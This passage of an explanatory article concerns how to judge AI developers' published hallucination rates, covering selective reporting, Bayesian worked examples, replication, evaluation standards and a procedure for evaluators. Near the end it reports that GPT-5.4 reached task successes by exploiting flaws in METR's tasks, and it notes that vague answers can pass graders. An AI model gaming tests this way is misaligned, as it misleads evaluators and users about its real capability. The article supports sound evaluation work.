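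A flag also doesn't show who was biased, or whether anyone was. It records the gap between two scores but not whether the developer's was better, and both scores may come from outsiders. In one flagged case, Hugging Face scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and the evaluator Arcadia Impact scored it at 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. Some flags may also come from mismatched names. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software that matches names across sources was right 77.4% of the time.

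To measure bias, someone would have to subtract the outsider's score from the developer's at matched settings and average the difference over many models. This is seldom possible with public data. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and looked for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Developers had stated them in 0.0% of cases and outsiders in 16.6%.

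### Four claims from one number

A published reduction in hallucinations can be used to support conclusions of very different strength. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant.

| Claim | Applied to GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| Reported number | OpenAI ran the test and obtained 52.5% |
| Test difference | The new model makes fewer hallucinated claims on OpenAI's high-stakes prompts |
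| Task claim | The new model hallucinates less on difficult medical, legal and financial questions |
| General claim | The new model hallucinates less |

A document that defines the rate and gives the result is enough to support the reported number. Fraud is unlikely here, but clerical mistakes are a realistic concern. OpenAI seems to have mislabeled a column in its o3-mini card, and the hallucination rates on its Astra announcement page changed and then changed back. A dated copy of the document guards against most of these problems, and the raw answers and grades would resolve the rest.

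A developer's test can establish a difference between two models on that test only if both ran on the same questions, with the same grader and settings. The gap must also be larger than chance would produce, and larger than could arise if the grader missed more of one model's errors than the other's. The developer can provide this evidence without outside help by publishing the number of prompts on which only one model failed and a human check of the grader on each model's answers. An outside rerun would make the finding more secure.

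The task claim extends the result to questions that were not in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A statistical model can estimate the second from the first, with a margin of error, if the benchmark's questions resemble a random draw from that population. A set of prompts on which an earlier model failed does not meet this condition. The best support for a task claim is a conceptual replication with new questions and a new grader.

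No single test, however large, can show that a model hallucinates less in general. That claim needs agreement across closed-book and grounded tests, short and long answers, and runs with and without search. GPT-5 made far fewer factual errors than earlier models in OpenAI's tests but barely beat GPT-4o on Vectara's summaries. When results diverge like this, the overall comparison depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each task.

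In a list of research questions, NIST warns that some AI test results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting" and asks how well tests before release predict performance afterwards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Press coverage often omits this difficulty. For example, AIgazine's headline that GPT-5.2 "slashes hallucinations by 40%" is a general claim based on one developer's test with one kind of prompt.

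### A worked example for the task claim

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's confidence in a claim:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, in favor of the task claim that a new model hallucinates less than its predecessor on a certain kind of question, because new models usually improve on old ones. Suppose also that the developer would publish a favorable result 95% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. After the developer publishes such a result, the odds become 2 × 0.95 / 0.50, which is 3.8 to 1, or 79%.

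These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any developer. The result depends most on the 50%. Changing it to 30% would leave the reader at 86%, and changing it to 70% would leave the reader at 73%.

One way to arrive at 50% is to consider how many tests a developer can choose from. Suppose that any one test has a 15% chance of favoring the new model when the claim is false, because of luck, faulty questions or a lenient grader. If a developer runs k independent tests and publishes the best-looking result, the probability that this result favors the new model is 1 − 0.85^k. That is 15% for one test, 28% for two, 39% for three and 48% for four.

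Developers of new models can divide by all questions or by attempted ones, count claims or responses, turn search on or off, and draw on several sets of prompts. These options overlap, so a developer would need more than four of them to reach 50%, but the direction of the effect is the same. Even an honest team will produce the same bias if it looks for bugs only when the new model does badly.

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the same claim with its own questions and its own grader. The chance of a favorable result is still 95% if the claim is true, but only 15% if it is false. A favorable result would raise the odds to 3.8 × 0.95 / 0.15, or about 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. An unfavorable result would lower them to 3.8 × 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.22 to 1, which is a probability of 18%. The outside test can therefore change the reader's confidence substantially in either direction,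 whereas the developer's favorable result raised it only from 67% to 79%.

The 96% applies only to the direction of the change. A reader could be nearly sure that GPT-5.5 Instant hallucinates less on medical questions without knowing whether the reduction is 50% or 10%.

#### When a developer publishes nothing

When developers report selectively, a missing result is also some evidence against the claim. Suppose a developer leaves hallucination results out of 40% of its cards for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of time, and otherwise publishes them only when favorable. It would then omit them 43% of the time if the claim were true and 70% of the time if it were false. A missing result would lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 67% to 55%.

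PersonQA's disappearance from OpenAI's cards is very weak evidence that GPT-5 did badly on the test, because developers also drop tests that no longer distinguish between models. It is still a reason to look for other evidence of how often OpenAI's models hallucinate about people.

#### When an outsider reuses the questions or the grader

A second test adds the most evidence when it could fail for different reasons from the first. The next table starts from the 79% above and keeps the 95% chance of a favorable result if the claim is true. The values in the middle column are assumed.

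| Second test, with a favorable result | Chance of that result if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's questions and grader | 75% | 83% |
| New questions, developer's grader | 40% | 90% |
| New questions and new grader | 15% | 96% |

A rerun is still worth doing, because it is the right way to check the narrower claim that the developer's procedure produces the reported difference. If an outsider repeats the procedure and finds no difference, the reported result and everything that depends on it are in serious doubt.

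Outside evaluators can also share a weakness without reusing anything from the developer. If two of them grade with the same commercial model, or both draw their questions from Wikipedia, their results are less independent than they appear. Articles that all quote the same system card count as one source.

### Results that go against the developer's interest

OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, so a result like this can deserve more weight than a favorable one.

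Suppose that OpenAI would find and publish a result like this 40% of the time if o3 did hallucinate more on questions about people, and 2% of the time if it did not. The second figure is so low because a company has good reason to check an embarrassing number before publishing it. The ratio between the two chances is 20 to 1, so a reader who started with odds of 1 to 2 that the newer model was worse would move to 10 to 1, or 91%. The developer's reluctance to publish doesn't weaken the evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on that ratio.

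This argument addresses only the developer's motive. A faulty grader can make a new model look worse as easily as better, and an honest developer can publish the mistake. OpenAI's rate for o4-mini on the same test was also unflattering until the company restated it.

Publishing an adverse result doesn't always hurt the developer. OpenAI reported o3's errors but added that the model also made more claims that were accurate, which made the errors look less serious. Readers may also trust a company's favorable results more if it is known for candor. The o3 result is still better evidence than a favorable result of the same size from the same test, but it would be worth checking with a second test that asks different questions about people.

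### What sponsored drug trials suggest

Medicine has enough studies to measure how results differ when a company pays for a test of its own product. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favorable effectiveness results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

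The usual checks of a trial's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most criteria, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The advantage could come from decisions that these checks barely cover, such as which rival treatment to compare against, at what dose, and which results to publish. Hallucination tests involve similar decisions. A system card could describe its grader and prompts perfectly and still report a comparison that the developer chose because it looked good.

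However, the ratio of 1.27 should not be applied to hallucination rates, because nobody has done the equivalent count for AI developers. Part of the medical difference may also arise because companies pay for trials of the products most likely to work, which would not be bias.

Many drug trials have to be registered in advance, and regulators may examine the data, while no comparable system covers hallucination tests. A developer can also rerun a test many times in a day before deciding what to publish, which a drug company can't do with a trial. But an outsider can test a released model in days for a modest sum, so a misleading claim about a popular model is easier to expose than one about a drug.

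### The case for developer testing

Three good reasons for developers to run their own tests involve things outsiders can't easily supply. The first is production data. Only OpenAI has a large sample of what people ask ChatGPT, and a hallucination rate on those prompts is closer to a user's experience than a rate on obscure benchmark questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that tests reflect the conditions of actual use as far as practical.

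Developers also have access to a model before its release, so they can publish a rate on the day customers start choosing and fix a problem before it reaches anyone. They keep access to older versions that outsiders may lose.

The remaining argument is that private questions resist contamination, which is why the network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. The concern is sound, though Scale has a commercial interest in raising it.

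A developer can keep all of these advantages and still let outsiders see the test. It can publish a random sample of prompts, answers and grades, along with its instructions for choosing prompts. Privacy limits what it can release from real conversations. Removing personal details helps, though OpenAI suspected that doing so had caused false alarms in a test of GPT-5.5. For sensitive conversations, the developer could invite an outside auditor to inspect the sample on its premises.

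Outsiders can also test models on their own unpublished questions and keep the answers from the developer. NIST has started to do this on a larger scale. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) says the agency's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on data that only the program holds. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't yet check the closed-book rates in system cards.

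An easier remedy for selective reporting is to register the test in advance. Before testing the new model, the developer would record which prompts, grader, comparison model and denominator it will use, and promise to publish the result whatever it is. It can keep the prompts secret by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. In the worked example, registration would reduce the chance of a misleading favorable result from 50% to 15%. One favorable result from the developer would then raise the reader's confidence from 67% to 93%, instead of to 79%.

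That figure is a best case, because registration doesn't stop a developer from training on the questions or correct a bad grader. The practice also barely exists yet. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registered plan, and the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. They mention PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for AI tests that could fill it.

Outside evaluators have incentives of their own. NPR describes an unequal relationship between them and the companies they assess, with possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a developer for early access or income may hesitate to publish unfavorable results. The 15% in the worked example applies to an evaluator that chose its own questions and would have published either result. The figure should be higher for an evaluator that needed the developer's permission to publish.

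### What current standards cover

Neither NIST nor the international network currently has a standard that explains how to interpret a hallucination rate. The closest is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests with a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

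Two later NIST drafts are less relevant. In August, NIST (2026) released AI 200-2, a general evaluation framework, for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, concerns how much AI helps people perform tasks and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network has finished its first guidance. Two of the guidance's recommendations apply directly to hallucination tests. Evaluators should score every model with the same criteria and graders, and check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample. However, the guidance excludes interpreting results and testing a model's propensity to behave in a certain way.

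That second exclusion matters because a hallucination rate reflects both a capability, whether the model knows the answer, and a propensity, whether it guesses when it doesn't. Much of the difference between Astra and its predecessor on AA-Omniscience seems to be in propensity.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also leaves claims about propensity for later work, and its advice is meant for tests of capabilities and safeguards. Its advice on comparisons still applies well to hallucination tests. Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both models, and their reports should state the claim, the exact system tested and the checks for contamination, refusals and faulty questions.

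OpenAI's advice on capability tests applies less well to hallucination tests. For capability tests, it wants evaluators to draw out a model's best performance with suitable tools and a generous budget. A hallucination test run that way would probably understate the rate for people who use a free chatbot at its default settings. A hallucination test should use the same setup as the users in question.

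OpenAI's own cards don't always meet the standard it recommends to others. OpenAI praises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, for announcing a change to its tests and running models again on the new version. But OpenAI gave no such account when its PersonQA figure for o4-mini changed.

Outside evaluators have an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, but in September 2026 NPR found that they still had no uniform set of rules. For now, an evaluator has to put together a procedure from these documents and the known weaknesses of hallucination tests.

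### A procedure for evaluators

The first six steps require only published material. The last one is for evaluators who can run the models themselves.

1. **Write down the narrowest claim.** Name both models with their dated versions, the test, the denominator, and whether the rate counts claims or responses. Save a copy of the card, since developers sometimes revise them.
2. **Rebuild the shares.** Work out the right, wrong and abstained shares for each model where possible, and check whether the ranking survives a change of denominator.
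3. **Check the comparison.** Find out whether the developer tested both models together with the same grader, search tools and reasoning effort, and whether an older model's failures determined the choice of questions.
4. **Compare the gap with the likely error.** Calculate a standard error if the card gives the number of questions. Then ask how large a difference in the grader's reliability between the two models would remove the gap.
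5. **Look for missing results.** Compare the card with the developer's previous ones. Note any test that has disappeared, any older score that has changed, and any unfavorable result that the announcement left out.
6. **Sort the outside evidence.** Separate reruns from conceptual replications, and set aside tests of other models or settings. Record what each outsider shared with the developer, including questions, graders, funding and early access.
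7. **Run a new test.** Fix the plan in advance, write new questions, give them to both models, and use a grader from another company. Have people check a sample of each model's answers, including some that the grader passed. Publish the result either way.

The new test doesn't have to be enormous. If the true gap is five percentage points, and one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, the formula for paired results shows that about 460 questions give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level, and about 770 give a 95% chance. A firm that wants to know which model is safer for its own work can draw the questions from that work, and it will learn more from the results than from any system card.

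People should read some of the answers even when the grader seems reliable. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4, which measures how long a task the model can complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks. The equivalent in a hallucination test would be answers too vague to be wrong, which a grader may pass but a user would find useless.

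#### Wording the finding

The wording should not overstate the evidence, and it should name whoever ran the test. Of these examples about the GPT-5.5 Instant claim, only the first describes the actual evidence. The others show what an evaluator could write if an outside test appeared.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Developer's result only | OpenAI reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant on its own high-stakes prompts. No outside test was found. |
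| A rerun agrees | An outside evaluator repeated OpenAI's test and found a similar reduction on the same prompts. |
| A test with new questions and a new grader agrees | OpenAI and an outside evaluator both found fewer hallucinated claims on medical and legal questions. The reductions were 52.5% and 20%. |
| A test of the same task disagrees | OpenAI found a reduction on its own prompts, and an outside evaluator found none on similar ones. The reason is unknown. |

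"Confirmed" is too strong when an outside test matches only the direction of the developer's result, unless the sentence says that only the direction matched. A test that used different questions or settings doesn't justify "refuted". A relative reduction should come with the two rates used to calculate it, or with a note that the developer hasn't published them.

#### Withholding a conclusion

An evaluator should decline to say which model hallucinates less if the ranking depends on an unknown denominator, if the two rates come from different cards with no model in common, or if chance or a plausible grading error could explain the gap. The evaluator should also decline if a developer has restated one of the rates without explanation and the change is about as large as the gap, as in the PersonQA comparison of o4-mini with gpt-oss-120b.

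If two good tests of different tasks give opposite results, the evaluator can report a claim about each task and withhold only the general claim. Withholding a conclusion is not a finding against the developer. A result that nobody has checked may be accurate, so "untested" describes it better than "doubtful".
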